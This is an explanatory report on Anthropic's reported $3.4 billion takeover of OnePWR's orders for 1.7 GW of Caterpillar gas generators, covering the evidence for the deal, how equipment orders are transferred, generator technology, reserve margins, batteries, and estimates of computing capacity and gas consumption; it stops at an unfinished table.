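# Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase of gas generators for its data centers (November 2026)

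## What did Anthropic agree to buy?

In late September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired generators to power its data centers. The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a power developer in San Antonio, Texas. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar, and Anthropic took over those orders and the work of installing them. The Financial Times reported the deal on November 8, 2026, citing one person who knew about it. Both companies declined to comment, and nobody has named a site. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) gives these details on the technology site The Next Web, which had not independently confirmed the deal.

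### The buyer

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation headquartered in San Francisco, so its directors must weigh more than the shareholders' financial return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the other considerations as the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the company's stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

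Training and running AI models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing power. Its main suppliers are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also signed a series of deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Computing is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

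The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws, so Anthropic's rental contracts are also stated in gigawatts. A company funding statement on the website of GIC, the Singaporean investment fund, mentions agreements for future capacity, with up to 5 GW from Amazon and another 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. For capacity in use, ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), a Russian summary of trade-press coverage, gives an expected figure of more than 3.5 GW during 2026, with as much again to be added in 2027. The generators' 1.7 GW is about half of the 2026 figure, though a gigawatt of generators supports less than a gigawatt of computing.

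A company that rents finished computing has little reason to own a generator, because its cloud supplier arranges the electricity. Anthropic has begun to move away from this model with a program it calls Anthropic Direct, under which it leases data centers and chips separately. According to Forlini, it started making these commitments around September 30, 2026, within days of the reported generator agreement. Even under Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land, buildings and power, so buying generators goes beyond the arrangement the company has described to investors. The timing suggests that the generators are meant for Anthropic Direct sites, but no published account links them to one.

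### Power, energy and load factor

A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine supplies electricity. One gigawatt equals a thousand megawatts (MW). Energy is the total amount supplied over time, so a generator that delivers one megawatt for one hour produces one megawatt-hour (MWh). Manufacturers price generators by their power, but a generator's fuel use and emissions depend on how much energy it produces.

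The coverage does not specify whether the 1.7 GW is nameplate capacity, meaning the generators' maximum rated output, but equipment orders normally use that measure. A plant's average output is lower than its nameplate capacity because operators stop units for maintenance and hold others in reserve in case one fails, and because the data center's demand varies with the work on its chips. Load factor is average output over a period divided by nameplate capacity.

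If the generators ran at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would produce 1.7 GW × 8,760 hours = 14,892 gigawatt-hours, or about 14.9 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a million MWh. A lower load factor would reduce the total proportionally.

| Load factor | Average output | Energy in a year | Equivalent in US homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.70 GW | 14.9 TWh | 1.4 million |
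| 80% | 1.36 GW | 11.9 TWh | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 1.02 GW | 8.9 TWh | 850,000 |

The last column assumes that an American home uses 10.5 MWh a year, roughly the national average. The load factors are also assumptions, since neither company has published an expected figure. The 100% row shows only the upper limit. Eighty percent is a reasonable high case for generators supplying a steady computing load. Sixty percent would fit a plant that keeps many generators in reserve or a site that gets some of its electricity elsewhere.

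Load factor is also why nameplate capacity is a poor way to compare different kinds of power plants. A solar farm produces nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less energy in a year than a gigawatt of gas generators that run most of the time.

### How a data center gets its electricity

A data center can buy electricity from the local utility or from a plant that another company owns, or it can generate electricity with its own equipment. Large sites often combine these sources.

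Data centers ordinarily get their power from a utility. They connect to the public grid, sign a service agreement and pay the utility's rates, and the utility has to secure the generation. In a recent example from Oklahoma, Polaris DS had contracted 440 MW under service agreements with Oklahoma Gas & Electric. Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale of Polaris, puts the price at about $444 million in cash. The buyer, Core Scientific, plans to expand its Muskogee campus to about 1.5 GW by adding on-site power to the grid supply, but expects to lease only about 1.0 GW to customers. Cooling, electrical losses and reserve capacity presumably account for most of the difference.

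The second possibility is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy electricity from a plant that someone else owns. The developer raises the money, builds the plant and runs it. The customer commits to buying the output for many years, which persuades lenders to finance construction. In August 2026, the Texas power company NRG Energy announced a 1.2 GW gas plant on roughly these terms, backed by a 15-year contract, as Patel (2026) reports in *The POWER Interview*. The plant may be next to the data center or far away. Companies also sign PPAs for renewable energy, and POWER Magazine's *Apex Clean Energy Signs PPA with Meta for Solar Power* (2026) covers one for the output of a solar project in Texas.

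Under a PPA, the customer does not have to buy or run the plant, but may still bear the risk of rising fuel prices. In an amended filing of November 2, Anthropic told investors that it would bear the fuel costs at some planned data centers with on-site gas generation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that the filing does not connect those terms with OnePWR.

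A user that owns its power equipment has to pay for it up front and arrange fuel, maintenance and permits itself. If the data center opens late, the equipment sits idle. In return, the user controls where the equipment goes and when. Technology companies have started to accept this trade-off. Amazon bought Sunstone, a 1.2 GW solar and battery project, from a bankrupt developer, and Google bought an entire energy developer, Intersect, according to PV Tech's *Google finalises Intersect acquisition to bring data centre power in-house*.

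According to Stan, Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from the developer, OnePWR, which would have kept the generators. Anthropic ended up taking over the equipment orders instead.

### Behind the meter, and prime power against backup

Electricity is "behind the meter" when a plant generates it on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so it never travels over the public grid. The data center's operator can own the plant, or a developer can own and run it and sell the operator the electricity under a power purchase agreement (PPA). The site may also keep a grid connection for extra supply or emergencies.

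State law and utility regulation determine whether a customer may use behind-the-meter power. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that behind-the-meter and on-site arrangements are feasible "only in some jurisdictions", and that it expected data centers there to compete for the same gas and pipeline capacity (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). The OnePWR generators would probably run behind the meter, but this is an inference because the site is not known.

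The generators are much more likely to provide prime power, running continuously as the main supply, than backup power. All the coverage describes the purchase as a way to power data centers, and backup generators would not help a company that is short of electricity. Neither company has published a plan for how it will run them. Data centers have long kept backup generators, usually diesel ones, which run only during grid failures and tests. If 1.7 GW of generators ran as backup for 50 hours a year, they would produce 0.085 TWh. As prime power at a load factor of 80%, they would produce 11.9 TWh a year, 140 times as much, and fuel use would grow by about the same factor.

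### The stock market listing

The deal became public while Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In an IPO, the company can issue new shares to raise money, and existing owners, normally founders, employees and private investors, can sell some of theirs.

Before a company can sell shares this way in the United States, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. For a first offering, this is usually a Form S-1. It includes the prospectus given to investors, which contains the company's accounts, its large commitments and a long list of risks. The SEC reviews the filing and can ask for changes, but it does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's S-1 includes a notice to that effect. An S-1 is still stronger evidence than a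 press release, because a company that misleads investors in an S-1 can face lawsuits and penalties.

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, which gave it the option of going public after the SEC's review. It filed the public version on October 26. The generator agreement was made between the two filings, in late September. The Financial Times article appeared ten days before the share sale, so early coverage describes the listing as upcoming.

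On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO at $83 a share for 980 million shares. The company was selling about 956 million of them, for $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders were selling the rest. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, as Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, and the $81.3 billion total was a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

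### What the deal did not include

Anthropic did not buy OnePWR. The Financial Times reported that the developer remains a separate company and that none of its employees moved to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, citing Reuters, describes a takeover of existing equipment orders, not of the supplier. But Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR, announced the transaction as the sale of a "power generation platform", which could be mistaken for a whole business.

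Anthropic acquired a claim on generators that, according to Hong, should become available over the next two years, along with the engineering and construction capabilities to install them. It did not buy a working power plant. It is unclear who will install the generators. ServerNews reports that OnePWR will help, which the other accounts don't mention, but "capabilities" could also mean contracts that OnePWR had already placed with building firms.

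The $3.4 billion price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt and covers some installation work as well as the generators. A finished plant would probably cost more, because it also needs land, a gas pipeline connection, air permits and the electrical equipment that links the generators to the data center. None of the accounts lists any of these among the things Anthropic bought, and none mentions a supply of gas.

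## How did Anthropic come to take over OnePWR's generator orders?

OnePWR ordered the generators in about late 2024 from Caterpillar, the American maker of engines and construction machinery. OnePWR needed money to complete the purchase, and Anthropic took over the orders in late September 2026. Most of this account comes from the Financial Times (FT) and its one unnamed source, but a OnePWR press release from February 2026 and a notice from OnePWR's bankers support parts of it.

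### OnePWR before the sale

The FT reported in November 2026 that the orders were about two years old, which would date them to around autumn 2024. According to ServerNews, OnePWR placed them before a recent rise in prices. The original price and payment schedule are not public.

Power developers often order equipment before they have a customer for the electricity. The developer typically pays a deposit to reserve a place in the factory's schedule, pays more as production advances, and owes the balance around the time of delivery. Once a customer signs a long-term contract, the developer can borrow against the expected income. If payments come due before then, it must find the money elsewhere or risk losing its place and perhaps its deposit. OnePWR may have been in this position, but Stan writes only that it "needed money to complete the purchase", which could mean anything from a missed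 payment to a loan it had not yet arranged.

OnePWR did not mention a shortage of money in its public statements. On February 3, 2026, OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced that it had more than 400 MW of generating equipment in inventory and ready for installation, including the "balance of plant", the supporting equipment a power plant needs besides its generators. The company expected to receive more than 800 MW of additional capacity over the next 24 months. Together these made up the "more than 1.2 GW" in the headline, which OnePWR said would allow it to start up several projects in 2026 and 2027.

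OnePWR was offering to sell electricity rather than generators on their own. It described its plants as "owned-and-operated" and said it was designing systems for customers who would buy the electricity under long-term power purchase agreements. Its chief executive, David Coker, argued that access to equipment was not enough to solve the power shortage, and presented the company's own engineering, procurement and construction team as its advantage. Less than eight months later, OnePWR agreed to hand over more equipment than it had advertised.

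The February announcement is good evidence of OnePWR's business model but weaker evidence of how much equipment the company firmly controlled. It was an advertisement, and the equipment that OnePWR "expects" to receive could include orders it could not yet pay for. The announcement named no manufacturer, customer or site, so it does not confirm that the equipment came from Caterpillar.

### From buying electricity to buying the equipment

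Anthropic originally planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, which fits the business the developer was advertising. No published account explains why the plan changed, but OnePWR's need for money is a likely reason. Under a power purchase agreement, OnePWR would still have had to raise the money to buy the generators, and its lenders would have wanted to examine the contract and Anthropic's ability to pay for the full term. Anthropic could avoid that step by putting up the money itself. It may also have wanted more control over its power supply, since it was starting the Anthropic Direct program at about the same time. Nobody has reported which company proposed the change.

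### The bankers' notice

Before the FT wrote about the deal, OnePWR's bank, Piper Sandler, published a short notice about a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab", meaning a company that develops the most advanced AI models. Hong, writing in Fortune, says OnePWR sold its power generation platform, but puts only "frontier AI lab" in quotation marks, so "platform" may be the bank's word or a paraphrase.

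Investment banks publish such notices, known as tombstones, to advertise their work, and the notices usually give few details. Piper Sandler's *Premiere, Inc* (2026), for example, consists of one sentence about a "division carve out" and a few labels for the deal type and industry. It doesn't identify the division or the buyer.

The date of the OnePWR notice is uncertain. Hong places it in late September, which would match the FT's date for the agreement, but the notice's web address ends in 20260901, which suggests September 1. The Premiere notice, dated August 7, 2026, similarly has an address ending in 20260807. Piper Sandler's list of transactions from September 4 to October 15 doesn't include OnePWR, which also fits the earlier date, although the bank could have added an entry later or left it out.

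The dates may differ because the bank published the notice in late September but dated it to the first of the month, perhaps to avoid disclosing the exact day. The companies may instead have agreed on the main terms by September 1 and signed the final contracts a few weeks later. The FT's source may also have been wrong about the timing. The difference has little effect on the rest of the story, but it makes "late September" less certain than most coverage implies.

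### The FT report and its evidence

After the FT named Anthropic as the buyer on November 8, Bloomberg, Reuters and several technology publications also covered the purchase. Their articles mostly repeat the FT's information, so they do not independently confirm it. For example, Tom's Hardware attributes the late-September date to Reuters, but Reuters could not immediately verify the FT's account, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026).

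Piper Sandler's notice is the best evidence that does not depend on the FT's source. The bank worked on the sale, so it knew the seller and the price, and inventing a transaction would damage its reputation. The notice also makes it more credible that the buyer was Anthropic, since only a handful of companies fit the description "frontier AI lab" and could spend $3.4 billion on power equipment, but it does not rule out the others. The FT may also have taken the $3.4 billion figure from the notice, in which case the matching prices would not be independent evidence.

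Anthropic and OnePWR declined to comment to the FT and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or Fortune. US securities rules limit what a company can say publicly around a share sale, so Anthropic had reason to be cautious whether or not the report was right. OnePWR may have promised to keep the buyer's name confidential, which would explain both its silence and why its bankers left the name out. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's amended stock market filing of November 2 does not mention OnePWR. Neither company appears to have confirmed the deal, named a site or disputed the FT's account since then.

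| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OnePWR made a $3.4 billion sale to a frontier AI lab | Piper Sandler's notice, reported by Hong | Strong |
| Anthropic was the buyer | FT report, consistent with the notice | Fairly strong |
| The deal covered 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators | FT report | Moderate |
| OnePWR needed money, and Anthropic first planned to buy electricity | FT report, consistent with OnePWR's business model | Moderate |
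| The companies signed in late September | FT report, but the notice may date from September 1 | Moderate |
| The generators will be available within about two years | Hong and ServerNews, partly consistent with OnePWR's February schedule | Moderate |
| OnePWR will help with installation | ServerNews | Weak |

The ratings are judgments about the published evidence. A signed contract, or a statement from Anthropic, OnePWR or Caterpillar, would settle most of these points.

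### How a company takes over an equipment order

An order for generators is a contract that gives the buyer a right to receive the machines and a duty to pay for them. Another company can take over the order by assignment or novation, or by buying the company that placed it.

In an assignment, the original buyer transfers its rights under the contract to someone else. The new buyer normally also promises to make the remaining payments, but this promise does not release the original buyer from its obligation to pay. For example, a developer might order $100 million of generators, pay a $20 million deposit, and then assign the order to a technology company that agrees to pay the remaining $80 million. If the technology company fails to pay, the manufacturer can still demand the money from the developer.

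Most US states base their rules for such transfers on a model law, the Uniform Commercial Code. A buyer of goods can generally assign its rights unless the contract forbids it or the transfer would significantly increase the seller's burden or risk. The seller can ask the new buyer for assurance that it will pay. Contracts for expensive equipment often also require the manufacturer's written consent.

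In a novation, the manufacturer, the original buyer and the new buyer all agree that the new buyer will take over the contract and that the original buyer no longer has any obligations under it. In the example, the technology company alone would owe the $80 million. The manufacturer has to consent because it is giving up its claim against the developer. It may be glad to do so if the new buyer has more money.

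If the technology company buys the developer itself, the order does not have to be transferred, because the developer still holds the contract and owes the $80 million. The technology company also gets the developer's employees, debts, legal disputes and contracts with other customers.

| | Assignment | Novation | Buying the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the order afterward? | The new buyer | The new buyer | The same company, under a new owner |
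| Who owes the remaining price? | The new buyer, with the original buyer still liable | The new buyer alone | The same company |
| Does the manufacturer have to agree? | Often, depending on the contract | Yes | Only if the contract restricts a change of ownership |
| What happens to staff, debts and other contracts? | They stay with the seller | They stay with the seller | They remain in the company that changes owners |

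The FT's account rules out Anthropic buying all of OnePWR, but not part of it. Developers often put a project's equipment and contracts into a separate subsidiary that they can sell. If OnePWR did this, Anthropic could have acquired the Caterpillar orders by buying the subsidiary, while OnePWR and its employees remained independent.

The form of the transfer is not public. Novation would have suited OnePWR best, because it was short of money and would not have wanted to remain liable for billions of dollars of equipment. Caterpillar probably had to approve the transfer in some form, given the size of the orders, but none of the coverage includes a statement from the company.

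It is also unclear who receives the $3.4 billion. In the example, the technology company would owe the manufacturer $80 million and would also have to pay the developer for the deposit, and perhaps a premium for the developer's place in the queue. A deal's published value can include both the payment to the seller and the debts the buyer takes on. If the $3.4 billion includes both, much of it may go to Caterpillar. If the whole amount goes to OnePWR, Anthropic could also owe Caterpillar money, and the generators would then cost more than the $2,000 per kilowatt that the published figures imply.

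### Does the capacity add up?

OnePWR advertised more than 1.2 GW in February, but reportedly sold 1.7 GW in September. The two figures may cover different periods. The 24 months in OnePWR's announcement end in February 2028, while the two years in the November coverage run until about autumn 2028. OnePWR expected about 800 MW over its 24 months, an average of 33 MW a month. Another seven to nine months at that rate would add roughly 230 to 300 MW, for a total of about 1.5 GW. The rest could be capacity OnePWR already had in February, since it advertised "more than" 1.2 GW, or new orders it placed later, or both.

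This explanation assumes that Anthropic got the 400 MW that OnePWR already had in inventory. But the coverage describes a takeover of orders, which suggests that Caterpillar had not yet delivered the equipment. If the deal excluded that inventory, only the 800 MW of expected deliveries would count toward the 1.7 GW, leaving a gap of about 900 MW. OnePWR would then have had large orders that it did not advertise in February, perhaps because it had not found the money for them or because Caterpillar would deliver them later.

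The phrase "power generation platform" makes it less clear what the deal included. It could refer to a subsidiary holding the orders and related construction contracts, which would also fit the FT's account. But the FT's description is the better guide because it is more specific, bankers use "platform" loosely, and the word may not be Piper Sandler's.

### Who will install and run the generators?

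Reports that Anthropic acquired engineering and construction "capabilities" are hard to reconcile with the FT's report that no OnePWR employees moved. In February, OnePWR presented its construction team as part of the company. If the team stayed there, Anthropic could hire OnePWR as a contractor, which would fit the ServerNews report that OnePWR will help deploy the equipment. EconoTimes describes the package as including services to plan and build the installations, which OnePWR could provide without transferring its staff.

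None of the coverage identifies an operator for the plants. Under the original plan, OnePWR would presumably have run them itself, as it advertised. As the owner, Anthropic could pay OnePWR or another specialist to operate them, or leave the job to the data center's developer. A power plant needs staff to monitor the machines, schedule maintenance and keep emissions within permitted limits, and Anthropic has not publicly announced plans to build such a team.

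### When will they arrive?

Hong's two-year estimate is for when the generators will be "available", which could mean delivered or running. ServerNews refers to delivery. If the orders date from autumn 2024 and the last machines arrive in autumn 2028, some will have arrived about four years after they were ordered.

The generators will probably arrive in batches, so Anthropic could start using some of them well before the last ones leave the factory. Any generators from OnePWR's existing inventory could go to a site immediately. But if a site is not ready when its generators arrive, Anthropic will have to store them.

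## How do gas generators power a data center, and how much computing can 1.7 GW run?

A gas generator burns natural gas to turn a shaft, and an alternator on the shaft converts the motion into electricity. A large data center with its own power plant runs dozens or hundreds of these machines. After allowances for spare units, cooling and electrical losses, 1.7 GW of generators could supply about 1.1 GW to computing equipment. At 80% output they would burn about 0.27 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The computing power and gas use figures are estimates, because neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has published a site design.

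### From the pipeline to the chip

Gas normally arrives by pipeline, and the plant's operator pays for both the gas and its transport. A "firm" transportation contract reserves space in the pipeline up to a daily maximum, while the pipeline company can cut off "interruptible" customers when space runs short. A site without a grid connection also needs protection against a pipeline failure, as Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That protection could be a second pipeline, a store of liquefied gas, or generators that can burn another fuel.

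A piston engine ignites a mixture of gas and air with sparks, and the expanding gases push pistons that turn a shaft. A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that spin the shaft directly. In both, the shaft turns a magnet inside coils of wire in the alternator, producing alternating current.

More than half of the fuel's energy becomes heat instead of electricity. Caterpillar's *G3520H Performance Data Sheet* (2026), which covers one of the company's large piston engines, gives an electrical efficiency of 44% at full load. Most of the heat leaves in the exhaust and the engine's cooling water. Some plants use it to run absorption chillers, which produce cold water and could provide part of a data center's cooling. No account of the Anthropic deal mentions such equipment.

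Cables carry the electricity to switchgear, a set of circuit breakers that connects the generators to the site and isolates any part that fails. Transformers then lower the voltage, and power supplies in or near the servers convert the alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Batteries connect to the same system through inverters, which convert between direct and alternating current.

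The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. The pumps, fans and chillers that remove this heat also need electricity, so the generators have to supply more power than the chips use.

### Piston engines and gas turbines

Caterpillar makes large piston engines under its own name and gas turbines through a subsidiary, Solar Turbines. The two types differ mainly in size and fuel use.

Engineers measure a generator's fuel use by its heat rate, the fuel energy it burns per unit of electricity, usually stated in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. A lower rate means less fuel burned for the same electricity. Manufacturers normally calculate the rate from the gas's lower heating value, which leaves out the heat carried off by water vapor in the exhaust. Gas suppliers in the United States bill by the higher heating value, which includes that heat. For the gas in the G3520H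 data sheet, the higher value is 1,004 Btu per cubic foot, 11% more than the lower value of 905.

The table combines that data sheet with Caterpillar's product page for a similar engine (*G3520K 2567 kW*) and Solar Turbines' pages for three turbines (*Titan 130*, *Titan 250* and *Titan 350*). The last two columns are calculations that apply the 11% difference to every machine and assume the turbine figures use the lower heating value.

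| Machine | Type | Output per unit | Heat rate, lower heating value (Btu/kWh) | Heat rate, higher heating value (Btu/kWh) | Units in 1.7 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G3520K | Piston engine | 2.55 MW | 7,420 | 8,230 | 666 |
| G3520H | Piston engine | 2.49 MW | 7,978 | 8,850 | 683 |
| Titan 350 | Gas turbine | 38 MW | 8,495 | 9,420 | 45 |
| Titan 250 | Gas turbine | 23.1 MW | 8,775 | 9,730 | 74 |
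| Titan 130 | Gas turbine | 16.5 MW | 9,630 | 10,680 | 103 |

The G3520K's heat rate is a best case, based on its maximum efficiency of 46%. The G3520H figure is for an engine at 4,300 feet on an 85°F day, while the turbine figures are for standard conditions of sea level and 59°F. Turbines lose output in hot or thin air, so their disadvantage at a hot Texas site would probably be larger than the table shows.

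A heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, or 8.5 million Btu per MWh, is a reasonable assumption for a fleet of modern piston engines. It falls between those of the two Caterpillar models. A power company's filing with Kentucky's utility regulator, *PSC Request 6 Supplemental Response*, uses a similar annual average of 8,381 Btu per kilowatt-hour for piston engines and 9,717 for a gas turbine.

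Engines also keep most of their efficiency below full power. The G3520H burns 2.5% more fuel per kilowatt-hour at three-quarters load than at full load, and 8% more at half load. Gas turbines generally lose efficiency faster as load drops. A plant with hundreds of engines can also switch some off when demand falls and run the rest near full load.

In a joint paper, *Engines?* (Devine and Lyons, 2013), Caterpillar and Solar Turbines compared their technologies for combined heat and power (CHP), the use of a generator's waste heat as well as its electricity. They reported that engines can come online in 15 to 30 seconds in most cases. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CHP Reciprocating Engines* gives three to five minutes to reach full power, though some newer models take less than one. The figures may differ partly because an engine can connect to the site before it reaches full output. Holbrook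 and colleagues give five to eight minutes for aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted for power plants.

Engines run on gas at 1.5 to 5 pounds per square inch, so they don't need the compressors that turbines usually require. But turbines produce three to four times as much power on the same amount of land, according to Devine and Lyons.

Turbines also need less routine maintenance. They have no spark plugs or liquid cooling system, and the joint paper lists only a combustor replacement after about 60,000 hours. That is an optimistic description from a company that sells turbines, but engines do have many more parts that wear out. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Caterpillar schedule with an overhaul of the engine's upper parts after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. On this schedule, a plant with 544 engines running at all times would need about 240 overhauls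 a year, about a quarter of them major.

### Which type did Anthropic buy?

Nobody has published the generators' model or type. Stan, summarizing the Financial Times, describes them as "large generators" from Caterpillar. Tom's Hardware calls them gas turbine generators in its headline but gas-fired generators in its article. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, calls them "heavy-duty gas-fired generators". In the power industry, "heavy-duty" often refers to turbines of several hundred megawatts, far larger than any in Solar Turbines' Titan range, so Chang probably means only that the machines are large.

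The February 2026 inventory announcement from OnePWR Solutions does not settle the question either, because it mentions only "power generation equipment".

The generators seem more likely to be piston engines than turbines. Caterpillar sells piston engines under its own name and turbines under the Solar Turbines brand, which none of the coverage mentions. This is weak evidence, because a journalist could easily use Caterpillar's name for both. Recent orders for on-site power at AI data centers have moved toward piston engines, but OnePWR placed its orders in about 2024, and most early orders were for turbines. The purchase could also include both types.

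Anthropic has chosen piston engines before. Holbrook and colleagues report that the company signed a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, whose generator sets produce only 0.5 MW each.

Even if the generator model were known, its rating would need checking, because manufacturers allow a higher output for occasional use than for continuous operation. Caterpillar's *G3520 2500 kW* describes a generator set of almost the same size as the two engines in the table, but its 2,500-kilowatt rating is for standby use. If the 1.7 GW were standby capacity, the generators would provide less than that as a main power supply.

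### Why an off-grid site needs spare generators

The public grid draws on thousands of power plants, so customers rarely notice when one breaks down. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, or roughly six hours of outages a year. A single generator is much less dependable. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Catalog of CHP Technologies* (2015) gives a typical availability of more than 95% for piston engines. At 95%, an engine would be out of service for 18 days a year.

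With 680 engines at 95% availability, an average of 34 would be out of service at any time, and on some days more. If breakdowns were independent, a plant would need about 53 spare engines, 8% of the fleet, to have enough working units 99.9% of the time. The same calculation for 45 turbines of 38 MW gives eight spares, or 18%, because each breakdown removes a much larger share of the plant's output. Splitting the generators among several sites would increase the share of spares needed with either type.

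But breakdowns are not always independent. Faulty switchgear can disconnect a whole row of engines, and a heat wave can reduce the output of every machine. Operators also run engines slightly below full power so that if one fails, the others can immediately make up for it. A 20% reserve leaves room for all of this. For comparison, Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with a grid connection and 1,200 MW of generators, a reserve of 17%.

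The right amount of spare capacity depends on how much interruption the data center can accept. Some off-grid projects plan for 99% to 99.9% availability, or nine to 88 hours of outages a year, and expect to improve on this once they connect to the grid. An interruption does less damage to AI training than to a service with customers waiting for answers, because a training run can restart from its last saved state. Operators may therefore buy fewer spare generators for a site that only trains models.

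### Power swings and batteries

Training an AI model spreads one calculation across thousands of chips. The chips work at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so a whole building's power demand can fall and rise again within a fraction of a second.

These swings are hard for generators to handle because an alternator's speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second in the United States. When demand jumps, the extra energy at first comes from the motion of the shaft, which slows until the engine burns more fuel. One customer's swings have little effect on the public grid because so many heavy machines are spinning together, but an off-grid site has only a few hundred machines or fewer to absorb them.

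xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran into this problem at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, where it used gas turbines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, demand there jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Twenty megawatts is the full output of eight 2.5 MW engines, and no engine can start, stop or change its fuel supply that quickly. The swings also twisted the shafts between the turbines and their alternators back and forth, which wore them out faster. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla Megapack batteries.

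A battery can switch between charging and discharging in a small fraction of a second. It absorbs power when the chips pause and releases it when they resume, so the load on the generators stays nearly steady. It can also cover for a failed generator while a spare starts. Covering for a 2.5 MW engine for five minutes takes about 0.2 MWh, and covering for a 38 MW turbine for eight minutes takes about 5 MWh.

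The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, said in July 2026 that its data center customers' battery capacity averages 50% of their gas capacity. At that ratio, 1.7 GW of generators would need 850 MW of batteries. None of the coverage lists batteries among the equipment Anthropic bought.

Batteries cannot fully replace spinning generators during a short circuit, when the protection system needs a surge of current to detect the fault and open the right breaker. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current, but a battery's inverter can deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times. Sites that rely mainly on batteries, solar panels or fuel cells therefore often add synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that supply the surge without burning fuel. A plant full of piston engines already has hundreds of alternators that can supply it,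 as long as enough of them are running.

### How much computing can 1.7 GW run?

The calculation starts with the number of engines. At 2.5 MW each, 1.7 GW is 680 engines. Holding back 20% as a reserve leaves 544 engines to run the site:

1,700 MW × 0.8 = 1,360 MW

Part of this power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The industry measures this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that the site needs 1.2 MW for every megawatt of computing:

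1,360 MW ÷ 1.2 = 1,133 MW

That leaves about 1.1 GW for computing, or about two-thirds of the generators' nameplate capacity. The reserve and the PUE are assumptions, and the table shows how the answer changes with them.

| Share held in reserve | PUE of 1.1 | PUE of 1.2 | PUE of 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.55 GW | 1.42 GW | 1.31 GW |
| 10% | 1.39 GW | 1.28 GW | 1.18 GW |
| 20% | 1.24 GW | 1.13 GW | 1.05 GW |
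| 30% | 1.08 GW | 0.99 GW | 0.92 GW |
| 40% | 0.93 GW | 0.85 GW | 0.78 GW |

The top row would apply if the grid provided all the backup, or if the reported 1.7 GW already excluded spare units. The bottom row would fit a cautious off-grid design, or a site where heat and altitude reduce the generators' output. The type of generator matters mainly because it affects how much capacity must be kept in reserve.

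An OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, can be used to check the middle of the table. Holbrook and colleagues report that it will use more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each to run 1.4 GW of computing without a grid connection. That is at least 2,125 MW of generators, or about 1.5 MW for each megawatt of computing. At the same ratio, Anthropic's 1.7 GW of generators would support about 1.1 GW of computing.

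The number of chips that 1.13 GW could run depends on the chip model. If each AI chip used 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment, it would run about 570,000 chips. At 3 kilowatts each, it would run about 380,000. ServerNews expects Anthropic to exceed 3.5 GW of computing capacity in 2026, and 1.13 GW is about a third of that, though cooling may be counted differently in the two figures.

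The generators could all go to one very large campus. Holbrook and colleagues describe a planned Anthropic campus in Texas with more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation, but the similar capacity does not show that OnePWR's machines are meant for it.

### How much gas would the generators burn?

At an average output of 80%, the generators would produce 1,360 MW around the clock:

1,360 MW × 24 hours = 32,640 MWh a day

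32,640 MWh × 8.5 million Btu = 277,440 million Btu a day

A cubic foot of typical US pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the generators would burn 268 million cubic feet a day. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 90 billion cubic feet the United States uses daily.

This is a high estimate, because a plant that keeps 20% of its generators in reserve averages 80% output only if the data center draws its full power all the time. At 60% average output, gas use falls to 0.20 billion cubic feet a day. The type of generator affects gas use less than average output does, unless Anthropic bought smaller turbines.

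| Machine | Gas per day at 60% output (billion cubic feet) | Gas per day at 80% output (billion cubic feet) |
| --- | --- | --- |
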